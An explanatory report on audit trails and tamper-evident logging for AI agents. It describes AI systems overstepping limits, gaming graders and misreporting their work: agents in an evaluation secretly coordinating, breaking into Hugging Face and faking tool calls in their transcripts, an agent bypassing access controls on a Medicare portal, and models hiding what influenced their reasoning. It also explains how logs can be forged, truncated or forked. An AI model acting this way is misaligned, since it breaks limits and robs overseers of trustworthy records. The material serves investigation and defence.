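A conventional credit-scoring model takes a fixed set of facts about an applicant, such as income, debts and missed payments, and returns a number. It uses no tools and delegates no work to other agents, so a record of its tool calls and delegated authority would be almost empty.

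The lender needs to keep the value, source and date of every fact the model used. It also needs the model version, the score, the cut-off in force that day, any other lending rules it applied, the decision, and the reasons it gave the applicant. If an employee reviewed or overrode the result, the record should include their name and reasons.

The facts matter because a credit file changes from month to month. A conventional model returns the same score for the same inputs, so an investigator who has the original facts and the right model version can recompute the score exactly. This would reveal, for example, that the lender had used an out-of-date income figure. The booking agent's record has to preserve the output itself because nobody can count on reproducing it.

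A lender usually can't detect discrimination from one applicant's record. It has to compare many decisions, and may need to know the applicants' sex or ethnicity, which it would otherwise have good reason not to collect.

Ojewale and colleagues describe an invented case that falls between the booking agent and the credit score. A bank's chatbot recommends a mortgage to a customer, and the bank's underwriters later tell the customer it was unsuitable. The proposed audit trail would show which model and prompt were live and who had approved them. The researchers acknowledge that the bank would still have to analyse its logs and interview staff to find out why this customer received bad advice. If the bank had kept no copy of the conversation, it might not be able to establish what the advice was.

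### What the AI Act requires

Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk AI system must be able to log events automatically for as long as it exists. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, monitor it after its release, and oversee its operation. The required level of traceability depends on the system's intended purpose.

Only remote biometric identification has a list of minimum fields. An example is a camera system that compares passers-by with a police watchlist. Its logs must include at least:

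- the start and end date and time of each use
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

This minimum is more useful for investigating a false match than a missed one. If the system fails to recognise someone on the watchlist, there is no match, so the minimum doesn't require the operator to keep the image. The minimum also omits the model version and the threshold for declaring a match, though the general duty of traceability may well require both.

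Article 19 covers the provider, the party that places a system on the market or puts it into service under its own name. Article 26 covers the deployer, the party that uses the system under its authority. Each must keep the automatically generated logs it controls for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep these logs as part of the documentation that financial services law requires.

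Under a 2026 amendment, these duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and remote biometric identification. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

The booking agent probably isn't high-risk, so its developer would keep an audit trail out of prudence rather than legal duty. Assessing people's creditworthiness, however, is on the Annex III list. Some systems in listed fields are exempt from the high-risk category, for example because they do only a narrow procedural task, but Surapani and colleagues note that this exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Credit scoring generally involves profiling, so it would usually remain high-risk.

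Bengio and colleagues write that regulators and standards bodies are converging on audit trails that are automatic, tamper-evident and comprehensive enough to reconstruct a system's chain of decisions. Article 12 only partly supports this. It requires automatic recording but does not mention tamper-evidence, and a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose" could fall well short of a complete chain.

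### The status of prEN 18229-1 and ISO/IEC 24970

For most high-risk systems, companies will look to technical standards for the detail missing from Article 12. CEN sent prEN 18229-1 to its members for comment on 28 May 2026 and expects to publish it on 30 May 2027, which would leave companies about six months before the first deadline. Companies that follow the standard will be legally presumed to comply only once the EU cites it in its Official Journal.

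The draft ties some requirements to the kind of harm that could occur. If the harm is irreversible, the provider must keep logs until someone can identify and attribute it, which could take much longer than six months. But the draft counts damage to property as harm only when it can lead to injury or interfere with fundamental rights. A company that logged only events relevant to harm in this sense could leave out a mistake like the cancelled bookings.

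The draft refers to ISO/IEC 24970, a standard on logging by AI systems that is closer to completion. ISO's catalogue page, *Artificial intelligence*, lists the standard as "under publication", with final production steps taking up to seven weeks. DIN, the German standards body, already cites it as ISO/IEC 24970:2026 on its project page, *Artificial intelligence*. The European version may take longer, since CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) forecasts publication on 14 June 2027.

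According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a German engineering association's summary of an earlier draft, systems should create log entries during routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention. The draft gives the most detail on errors, including their severity, any retries and the recovery steps. The booking agent's faulty cancellation produced no error, so the entries from routine operation matter most in its case. The draft prescribes no fixed format, so two companies could both follow it and still produce logs that are hard to combine.

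### Full records and data protection

A complete log also contains customers' emails, travel dates and payment details, and may contain passwords if the agent has used them in a command. Bengio and colleagues cite Google's warning that logs are a target for attackers and need their own protection. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation may process only the personal data it needs for its purpose, and may not keep the data in identifiable form for longer than necessary.

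The usual precautions all cost an investigator something:

| Precaution | Benefit | Cost to an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Minimisation: leave out the text of emails | A thief who steals the log learns less | The hidden instruction that redirected the agent is missing |
| Redaction: remove names and contact details | Most readers can't identify customers | Entries about the same customer are hard to connect |
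| Hashes instead of text | Someone with a copy can check that it matches | Nobody can recover the text from the log |
| Access control: restrict who can read the log | Fewer people see private information | The investigator has to wait for permission and may see only part of the evidence |
| Early deletion | Old data can't leak | Evidence of slow-moving attacks disappears |

Ojewale and colleagues favour recording metadata, such as times and version numbers, over raw text. Their demonstration software logs hashes of requests and responses, with an optional short preview. That would work poorly for the mortgage chatbot. The bank could use the hash to confirm that a customer's saved copy of the conversation was genuine, but without a copy it could not learn from the hash what advice the chatbot gave.

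Hashing the email addresses in a log may not hide them, because someone with a list of addresses can hash each one and look for matches. A keyed hash, which nobody can compute without a secret key, prevents this as long as the key stays secret. It also gives the same customer the same code every time, so an investigator can still connect that customer's entries.

Redaction software can accidentally destroy evidence of an attack. Attackers sometimes hide instructions in invisible characters, which the software may remove when it cleans up text before storage. If an email's hidden instructions made an AI agent send out other customers' records, the stored copy would look harmless and the developer would have no sign of why the agent had sent them.

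The query in the faulty cancellation contains no personal data, so the developer can keep its full text along with the versions, permissions and row count. When a command does contain customers' details, the tool software can log its structure separately from its values, so that most investigations can be done without opening the values.

Ojewale and colleagues suggest a similar division, in which the main trail holds redacted summaries and points to fuller logs with stricter access. The booking developer could encrypt the original emails, keep them for a shorter time than the main trail, and record each time someone opens one. If an incident came to light, the developer would need to promptly stop deleting the relevant emails. An attack that stayed hidden beyond the shorter period would still leave a trace in the main trail, but the email that started it would be gone.

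Surapani and colleagues also propose differential privacy, which adds random noise to statistics so that they reveal little about any one person. It could help a company publish how often its agents make mistakes, but it is poorly suited to investigating a single cancellation because the investigator needs the details of that event.

Surapani and colleagues point out that the GDPR does not specify the minimum record that would make an autonomous system accountable. A team therefore has to justify each field that contains personal data, and the threat model is a good source of reasons. The booking developer can justify keeping emails for a while because the threat model lists them as a route for prompt injection. It would be harder to justify storing a customer's whole booking history every time the agent looks up one date. Erasing a customer's data on request is also difficult, because the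 log is designed to reveal alterations.

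## What a record can and cannot prove about a decision

The record of the faulty cancellation shows which command the agent ran, when it ran it and who had asked for what. The developer may also want to use the record to reproduce the mistake by sending the same instruction again, or to learn why the model left out the condition about payment.

Reconstruction means establishing what happened. Reproduction means repeating a run from the same starting point and getting the same output. Explanation means identifying what caused the model to produce that output rather than another.

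A good log is enough to reconstruct what an agent did. The stored command and the database's row count show that the agent cancelled 412 bookings, and a correct command from the model tomorrow wouldn't change that. But the log doesn't guarantee that anyone can repeat the run. Even if the model omitted the condition in every repeat, the developer still wouldn't know why.

### Why the same prompt can produce different answers

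A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software around it usually picks one partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The same prompt often produces different answers even at temperature zero, when the software always takes the most probable token and the answer should not change.

The trouble starts with arithmetic. Computers store a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of digits, so most additions involve some rounding. The total can then depend on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, gives an extreme example:

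(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, rounding removes the 0.1 when it is combined with the huge number. Rounding differences inside a language model are usually far smaller, but they matter when two tokens are almost equally probable. If rounding puts the other token ahead, the model outputs that one, and everything it generates afterwards is based on different text.

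Thinking Machines Lab argues that the order of the arithmetic changes mainly because of batch size, the number of requests that a server processes together. The small programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, split up their sums differently for large and small batches. Users can't see how busy the server is, so the variation looks random to them. People often blame the graphics chip's many cores, which work in parallel and may finish in any order. But when the lab's researchers repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip, the results were identical to the last digit.

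To measure the effect, the researchers gave Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. The answers first differed at token 103, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". With new kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers matched.

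Both birthplaces are correct, so the first split was harmless. A split where the booking agent writes the payment condition could cancel 375 paid bookings. But the figure of 80 comes from one prompt with long answers, and a short database command has fewer places to diverge.

Making answers repeatable slows the server down. In a separate test on a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, a server took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds and an improved one took 42, about 62% longer than normal. The researchers had made little effort to optimise it. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) puts the overhead of full determinism at about 34%. Morph sells AI tools for editing code, and its figure is weaker evidence than a test with a published set-up, but some improvement on the first attempt is plausible. At that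 rate, a provider would still need about a third more computing time for the same work.

### What the user of a hosted model cannot fix

The booking developer can save the prompt, the settings and the model version that Anthropic's API returns, but can't choose the batch size, chips or kernels. Thinking Machines Lab notes that even a calculation that repeats perfectly on one machine may give a different value on another chip or software version. The version name is only the provider's claim about which weights are running, although tests for a substituted model can provide some evidence. If the provider retires the model, nobody outside the company can rerun it.

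An agent's decision is even harder to reproduce, because the world it acts on changes. To repeat the cancellation, the developer would have to restore the bookings table to its state at 09:14 on 3 March. For a longer task, the developer would also have to give the model the recorded result of every earlier tool call, since a live website or inbox would now return something else.

The saved output is therefore the evidence of what happened, while a rerun tests how the model tends to behave. If the model writes the faulty command in 7 of 100 reruns, the developer can use that rate in the threat model, but not to determine whether the agent cancelled the bookings.

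### Whether written reasoning names the real cause

Many models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text may not fully explain the answer. The model generates it token by token like any other output, and something in the prompt can influence the answer without appearing in the reasoning.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested how often a model's written reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint moved a model to the suggested answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

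The researchers also trained models on tasks where a planted shortcut earned a reward for wrong answers. The models learned to take the shortcut on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six set-ups they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

If the agent's reasoning doesn't mention a factor, that is therefore only weak evidence that the factor didn't affect the decision. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that a false note in the booking agent's memory caused a refund. Suppose too that the agent would mention the note a quarter of the time if it had caused the refund, and never otherwise. If the reasoning doesn't mention the note, the probability that it caused the refund falls only to about 43% (0.375 / 0.875).

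A mention of the note is stronger evidence, since it shows that the model had processed the note and connected it to the task. It doesn't prove that the note was decisive, because the model might have paid the refund without it.

These rates come from tests of early 2025 models on questions they could answer in one step. A model can follow a hint without working anything out, so it doesn't have to mention the hint in its text. But to carry out a plan over hundreds of steps, a model has to write down much of what it will need later. This probably explains why the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were, in OpenAI's words, "highly explicit" in their reasoning about attempts to deceive the program that graded them.

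Recorded reasoning is good evidence of what a model noticed and which plans it considered, but poor evidence that nothing else influenced the result. An investigator should check any motive the reasoning suggests against what the agent did.

### Rerunning with one thing changed

Chen and colleagues knew that a hint had mattered only because they had also asked the question without it. An investigator can do the same with a real incident by restoring everything the model received, changing one item, and seeing whether the behaviour changes. This is called a counterfactual rerun.

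For the suspicious refund, the developer would take the complete text the model received just before issuing it, and run the model on that text 100 times with the note and 100 times without it. Suppose the model pays the refund 40 times with the note and 5 times without it. About 5 of the 40 refunds might have happened anyway, so the note was necessary for at least 35 of the 40, or 87.5%. With 100 runs on each side, chance could move the 35-point gap by about 10 points either way.

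This is better evidence of a cause than the model's own account, and it works even if the note never appears in the model's reasoning. But it gives a probability for the incident and can't show what happened inside the model on that occasion. It can also miss a cause. If either of two notes is enough to trigger the refund, removing just one changes nothing, and the developer might wrongly rule out both.

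Deleting the note shows whether its presence affected the decision, but replacing it with a true note about refunds shows whether its content did, which is closer to what the developer wants to know. Long runs are the hardest to test because, after the first action that differs from the record, the recorded tool results no longer apply and someone has to simulate the rest of the run.

A replay can also change the model, as Anthropic did when it replayed the Mythos 5 run that targeted a real software project. Mythos 5 attacked far more often than the other models, so part of the cause lies in Mythos 5, but the replays don't show what in its training produced the difference.

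### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit known software flaws, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, the same day that an outside investigation appeared, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

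The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each with one agent's actions and reasoning, and a copy of the message board the agents had improvised, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. From these records they established that roughly 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and most or all of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators could trace individual messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and put the main events in order.

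They also checked how complete their evidence was, using a method that would suit any large log. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that wrote each one. From this sample, they estimate that the agents in their set wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages. Because many transcripts had gaps, the evidence covered only a little over 90% of the activity itself.

Separate records linked the two companies' investigations. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to unusual activity on its systems, but nothing yet connected that activity to the breach Hugging Face had announced three days earlier. The next day, according to OpenAI, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an account with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its breach response. Its investigators had also found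 the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account.

The records left several questions open:

- **Timing.** The transcripts had no times for individual actions. Wijk and colleagues estimated them and checked the method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.
- **Why the attack faded.** A large share of the agents stopped at once at about 01:30 on 12 July. The investigators suspect that some outside process killed them, but don't know.
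- **Earlier messages.** OpenAI switched to a fresh server on 6 July, which cleared an older message board. OpenAI reports that it preserved the old server's storage, but the investigators saw only one transcript from before the switch.
- **Later edits.** OpenAI copied the newer board on 20 July, by which time agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. The investigators think it unlikely that agents altered the messages but can't exclude it.

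A more serious doubt is whether the transcripts are accurate. At least 96 of them, about 7%, contained faked tool calls, in which the transcript showed one command while the agent ran another. All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but their automated search missed some known cases, and a better fake would be harder to spot.

OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed affected "the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". This is hard to reconcile with the 96 transcripts, unless the graders and monitors used a different record from the one the investigators received. The disagreement matters because a reconstruction can be no more reliable than the record it is based on.

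The agents' reasoning was unusually helpful for establishing motive. It suggested that most of them joined the attack to learn how the ExploitGym grader worked, and knew it was outside their task. Many wanted to fake the record of their actions, but they showed little interest in disguising their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why, but suggest it may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, so the models had little reason to expect a grader to read them.

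That makes the stated motives more believable in this case. In the examples the investigators saw, agents that planned to alter their transcripts always wrote about fooling the automated grader, never people. But searching written reasoning can only find intentions that an agent wrote down.

The investigators couldn't read most of the material themselves, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack. These agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. One summarised a malicious code change that had a misleading description, but didn't make clear that the description was deceptive. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the judgements about motive.

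Nobody could rerun the main model because OpenAI had shut it down, encrypted it and barred its own researchers from using it. This was sensible containment, but it ruled out the most informative tests, such as checking whether an agent would have joined the attack if its task had been solvable. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR now wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved.

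The available evidence points towards the impossible tasks. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These were 22% of all the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to use the board the longer they could work. An agent with an unsolvable task has more reason to keep going, so the two effects are hard to separate. Reruns with equal time limits and only solvable tasks would help.

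The closest thing to a counterfactual rerun was a test OpenAI built later, which measures how often a model compromises systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI used the system prompt and surrounding software from its public products. Both changed together, so the result doesn't show which one helped. The result also comes from new runs, so it can't establish that the same change would have prevented the July attack.

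Some of the records had been available for weeks. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an improvised message board. The on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI says the messages' importance was not apparent at the time to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents.

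### The Medicare statistics portal

Nine days before that alert, another OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government website without the company noticing. The site publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that the agent was researching public spending on medicine for an internal evaluation. When the website denied it some information, the agent got around the restriction. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. The government said it did not believe the agent had accessed any personal information, though its investigation was continuing.

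| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the portal |
| 11 August | OpenAI discovers the access |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal |
| 11 September | Services Australia reads the email |
| 15 September | Services Australia notifies the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details |

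Enough evidence from the June run survived for OpenAI to work out what had happened. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on reporting by the Guardian, says that the email named the affected page and a report file, and explained that the model had made the server run its instructions without an account or password. This detail suggests a record of the agent's actions, but doesn't show whether OpenAI worked from a transcript, a network log or both. TechRadar adds that the agent wrote files to an internal server and that their contents were not public.

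The reason nobody noticed for 54 days is less certain. OpenAI says it found the access while reviewing old training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face incident. The most likely reason for the delay is that nobody had searched the stored evidence for this kind of behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that hindsight made such cases easier to find in past runs. The sequence of events suggests that Services Australia learned of the access from the email, not from its own monitoring. The agent had come in through the public reporting interface, so its requests may have looked like ordinary traffic.

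OpenAI then took another 30 days to tell the agency. Bot Mutiny reports that the company said it had wanted to finish its investigation and provide a detailed account, but admitted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Services Australia could have started checking its server as soon as it knew the date and the affected page, even without knowing why the agent had gone in.

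## Making logs hard to alter without detection

An audit trail is weak evidence if the people or programs it describes can rewrite it. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face faked tool calls in their own transcripts, and agents gained administrator access to the system that held their messages.

On the booking platform, an administrator might alter the log to hide a costly mistake, and an intruder might alter it to erase traces of a break-in. The agent could also alter the log, because it can run shell commands and change any file its account can reach. It might do so because of instructions in a hostile email, or to make a failed task look successful.

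Someone who controls a log could edit, delete or reorder entries, or keep two versions of the log and show them to different people. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tests a logging system for agents against these four kinds of tampering. Someone who controls the log could also keep an event out of it altogether, which is much harder to detect.

### What tamper evidence promises

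Nobody can alter a tamper-proof log, while a tamper-evident log may be altered but an auditor can detect the change. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes tamper-proof systems in which the computer sends each entry to storage that nobody can rewrite, then waits for it to arrive. This takes special hardware and slows the computer down, so designs for AI agents usually use tamper-evident logs instead.

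An append-only log accepts new entries but does not allow changes to old ones. Often only the logging software enforces this, so an administrator who controls the disk can bypass it.

Tamper evidence does not guarantee that a log contains every event it was supposed to record, or that it describes those events accurately. A program can leave out an event or describe it wrongly, and then make the flawed log tamper-evident.

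### Hash chains

A hash chain ties each entry to all the entries before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry(i))

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, entry(i) is the content of the entry, and h(0) is an agreed starting value.

Suppose the log of the faulty cancellation has three entries, and an administrator changes the row count in the second from 412 to 37, the number of bookings that really were unpaid. The digests below are invented and shortened.

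| Entry | Stored digest | Digest recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The developer asks the agent to cancel old unpaid bookings | 7a1f | 7a1f |
| 2. The command changes 412 rows (now "37 rows") | c05e | 91bd |
| 3. The agent reports that the task is finished | 3e88 | d2f4 |

An auditor who recomputes the chain finds a mismatch at entry 2. If the administrator replaces c05e with 91bd, the mismatch moves to entry 3, because entry 3's digest depends on entry 2's.

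But the administrator can replace that digest too. Anyone can run the hash function, so whoever controls the whole log can edit an entry and recompute every hash after it. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system for screening AI-assisted genome design, acknowledges that its own log has this limit. Its hash chain detects accidental damage and tampering by people without full control of the log, but not a rewrite by someone who has it.

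Cutting entries off the end of a log is even easier, because the first two entries of a valid three-entry chain also form a valid chain. Negi and Beshane (2026) report that the verifier in *PerceptFence*, their privacy filter for AI assistants that watch a shared screen, accepts a log with its end missing, and even an empty log. The verifier is working as designed, since nothing in a shortened chain shows that it used to be longer. The remedy in *BioFirewall* is to keep the latest digest and the number of entries outside the log.

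Tests can overstate how well hash chains detect tampering if the simulated attacker doesn't recompute the digests that follow an edit. Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a 10,000-entry log at ten positions, and the chain alone exposed nine of the ten edits. It missed the edit to the final entry because their design stores each entry's digest in the next entry. An attacker who recomputed the later digests would have avoided detection at all ten positions.

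### Keys that the agent cannot reach

The administrator could not recompute the digests if each one depended on a secret key. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tried five kinds of tampering, 100 times each, on a chain built with keyed hashes, and the verifier detected all 500 attempts. This confirms that someone without the key can't forge an entry. However, none of the five methods removed entries from the end of the chain, which a key doesn't help detect.

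An auditor needs the key that created a keyed hash to check it, so the auditor could also forge log entries. A digital signature avoids this problem because the auditor needs only the public key.

The booking agent can read every file on the workstation, so a signing key stored there would offer little protection. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) keeps the log outside the area where the agent can write. That is sensible, but in one of 66 attacks on the real sandbox, the agent silently deleted a test file outside its workspace, because the sandbox blocked such deletions only on the workspace's drive. The booking developer would do better to run the log and the signing software on a separate machine that accepts new entries from the agent's tools and nothing else.

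Even then, an intruder who stole the key in June could forge entries for May. Forward security, which the cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee defined for logs in 1997, protects the older entries. The logging software seals each entry with a different key and computes the next key from the current one:

K(i+1) = G(K(i))

Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, described a method that stops an intruder from reading earlier log entries, or from changing or destroying them without detection. It requires little computation. Each entry has its own key, computed from the previous key with a one-way function, G, so nobody can work backwards from a later key to an earlier one. The software erases each key as soon as it has used it. The auditor keeps the first key, K(0), in a safe place and can compute all the others from it. An intruder who arrives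 at entry 500 finds only the current key and cannot use it to recover the keys for entries 1 to 499.

An intruder may still alter a log entry before it is sealed. Many loggers queue events and process them a moment later, so a fast attacker can take control of the machine and change the queue in between. Nitro, a system built by Zhao and colleagues, closes this gap by sealing each event immediately, inside the operating system's kernel.

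They also describe an attack on loggers that store their seals unencrypted beside the entries. An intruder deletes the most recent entries and puts back an older seal that matches the remaining entries. Nitro encrypts the seals it stores, so the intruder can't reuse them.

Forward security does not protect log entries written after a break-in, because the intruder has the current key and can use it to seal false entries. It should at least preserve the evidence of how the intruder got in.

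### Merkle trees and signed roots

A hash chain is awkward for checking a single entry. If a customer disputes one cancellation, an auditor has to process every later entry to connect that entry to the latest digest.

A Merkle tree makes this much quicker. Suppose a log has four entries with digests a, b, c and d. The software hashes them in pairs, then hashes the two results together to get the root:

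root = H(H(a, b), H(c, d))

To prove that the third entry is in the log without showing the auditor the other three, the operator supplies an inclusion proof consisting of d and H(a, b). The auditor computes c from the entry, combines it with d and then with H(a, b), and checks that the result equals the root.

Each extra level of the tree doubles the number of entries it can hold but adds only one hash to the proof. Twenty levels can hold 2²⁰ (1,048,576) entries, so a proof for one entry in a log of a million takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

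The operator signs the root at regular intervals, and an auditor who keeps an old root can later check that the log has only grown. If the four-entry log grows to eight, the new root is the hash of the old root and the root of entries 5 to 8:

new root = H(old root, root of entries 5 to 8)

In a consistency proof, the operator supplies the root of the new half, and the auditor combines it with the old root and compares the result with the new root. If anyone had changed one of the first four entries, the result would not match. Other log sizes need a few more hashes, but the number grows very slowly as the log gets longer.

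*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) traces this design from early work on timestamping to its internet-wide use in Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Anyone can search these logs for certificates issued without permission.

### How an operator could show two histories

A log operator can still keep two trees and sign the root of each. In a dispute over a cancelled booking, the platform could show its bank a log in which the customer cancelled, and show the customer one in which the agent did. The bank and the customer would each receive a signed root and valid proofs, so they would discover the deception only if they compared roots.

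Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this with ten forked logs. Neither their hash chain nor their Merkle tree exposed any of the forks. The verifier detected all ten once it could compare the roots with copies published outside the system.

Independent parties called witnesses can make the comparison routine. Each witness remembers the last root it saw. When the operator publishes a new one, the witness asks for a consistency proof and signs the new root only if the proof is valid. Auditors reject any root without enough witness signatures. If auditors require signatures from four of five witnesses, two conflicting roots need eight signatures in total, so at least three witnesses must have signed both.

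Witnesses see only digests, so they learn almost nothing about the platform's customers. They also don't check whether any entry is true.

The witnesses must be independent of the operator. As *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out, an append-only log run by the same organisation may provide tamper evidence, but everyone must still trust that organisation. The developer could ask an accountant or the payment company to be a witness, though a single witness might be persuaded to sign two roots.

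### Whether an action may proceed before its record is safe

If the agent cancels a booking and the power fails before the record reaches the disk, the booking is gone from the schedule and the log contains no record of why. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, argues that every design must either make the action wait for its record or accept that a crash can destroy the record of an action that has already happened.

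Beshane built a prototype, RuntimeGuard-AI, that checks a request against a policy, records the decision and returns a signed receipt. In its buffered mode, it hands the record to the operating system, continues at once and notes on the receipt that the record is not yet safe. In its synchronised modes, it waits for the disk to confirm the write. A client who keeps the receipt can later demand that the operator produce the matching record.

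| System | Design | Throughput | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| RuntimeGuard-AI, buffered | Signed receipt before the record is safely on disk | 27,193 requests a second | 0.14 ms (median) |
| RuntimeGuard-AI, synchronised | Signed receipt after the disk confirms | About 242 requests a second | 16 ms (median) |
| Agent Flight Recorder | Hash chain, with a Merkle tree for every 100 entries and a root for a public blockchain | Not reported | 0.048 ms (median); about 30 ms for the slowest 1% |
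| Jing's ledger, after repair | Append-only file that one program at a time can write to, with a forced write to disk | Not reported | About 4.5 times the delay before the repair |

Waiting for the disk made RuntimeGuard-AI more than 100 times slower. Beshane ran the main test with four programs sending requests at once. When the prototype waited for the disk, the delay was about 4 milliseconds with one program and 32 with eight, because it writes records one at a time to keep them in order. The cryptography took little time by comparison, as the prototype built and signed a Merkle tree of 100,000 records in 97 milliseconds.

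The Agent Flight Recorder's median delay is much lower, but the two systems don't offer the same protection. A delay of 0.048 milliseconds is too short for the kind of forced write that took 4 milliseconds on Beshane's computer, so a crash could presumably erase some recent entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe the 0.048 milliseconds as added delay, but plain logging took 0.020 milliseconds in the same test, so the protection itself added about 0.027 milliseconds.

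The booking agent's tool software should wait until the log record is on disk before it changes a booking, issues a refund or sends an email. The four-millisecond wait is negligible beside the time a language model takes to write a tool call, and a small platform won't make 242 changes a second. A much busier service could write a group of records together and then allow all the corresponding actions.

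The tool software should log each command before running it and add the result afterwards. A single entry written beforehand can't include the result, and one left until afterwards might never be written. If the computer crashes in between, the developer will find an entry without a result and know to check the database.

The developer also has to decide what happens when the log stops working. RuntimeGuard-AI refuses further requests after a failed write. This protects the record, but an attacker can then shut down the agent by filling the disk. The booking agent could keep answering simple questions without a working log, but it should stop making changes.

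Ordinary software faults can also lose entries. Jing found that the ledger recorded every step when one program wrote to it at a time. When two programs wrote at once, 9.66% of the records disappeared, and with eight, 31.32% did. Letting only one program write at a time, and forcing each write to disk, prevented any loss in every repeat. The software that read the ledger also skipped damaged lines without warning, so Jing added a separate check to count them.

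Loggers can also lose entries under heavy load. In stress tests by Zhao and colleagues, existing systems lost 31% to 98% of entries, while Nitro lost almost none. An attacker could exploit this weakness by flooding a machine with harmless events just before taking an action they want to hide.

A large log can also slow the agent if the agent's software has to search it before each action. Jing's software took 164 milliseconds to find a recent approval among 50,000 lines, but less than one millisecond once it searched from the newest entry backwards. Finding the oldest entry still took 228 milliseconds.

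### Events that never enter the log

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Yue Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that no seal can show that a log is complete. Suppose an agent sends two approved emails and logs both. If it also sends a third, unapproved email and leaves it out, the log is identical, so no method that reads only the log can tell the two cases apart. Signatures, hash chains and witnesses don't change this, because they protect only submitted entries.

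The hash chain and timestamped Merkle roots in *Mandato* (2026) can reveal that an entry has disappeared since the last root, but not that an action was never logged. The paper therefore goes too far in claiming that an auditor can verify the log's "completeness and integrity" without trusting the operator.

A hash chain seals false entries as easily as true ones. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hearsay* on the harness, the software that runs an agent's tools and usually writes its log. They added a hash chain to one harness and made it falsify 28 records as it wrote them. The harness left out the model's reply in half of the records and invented a sentence in the other half, and all 28 chains passed verification.

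Logs can also have gaps when no one has tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used programming agent, accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model sends several together, SWE-agent rejects the whole reply and records neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found that tool calls were missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs for this or a similar reason. The rejected calls did no damage, but an investigator checking what the model had tried to do would not see them.

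Reading a record carefully is a much less reliable way to detect alterations than comparing it with a second record. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records. Of three AI models, the one best at telling altered copies from untouched ones flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the untouched ones. Human readers flagged 37% and 10%, respectively.

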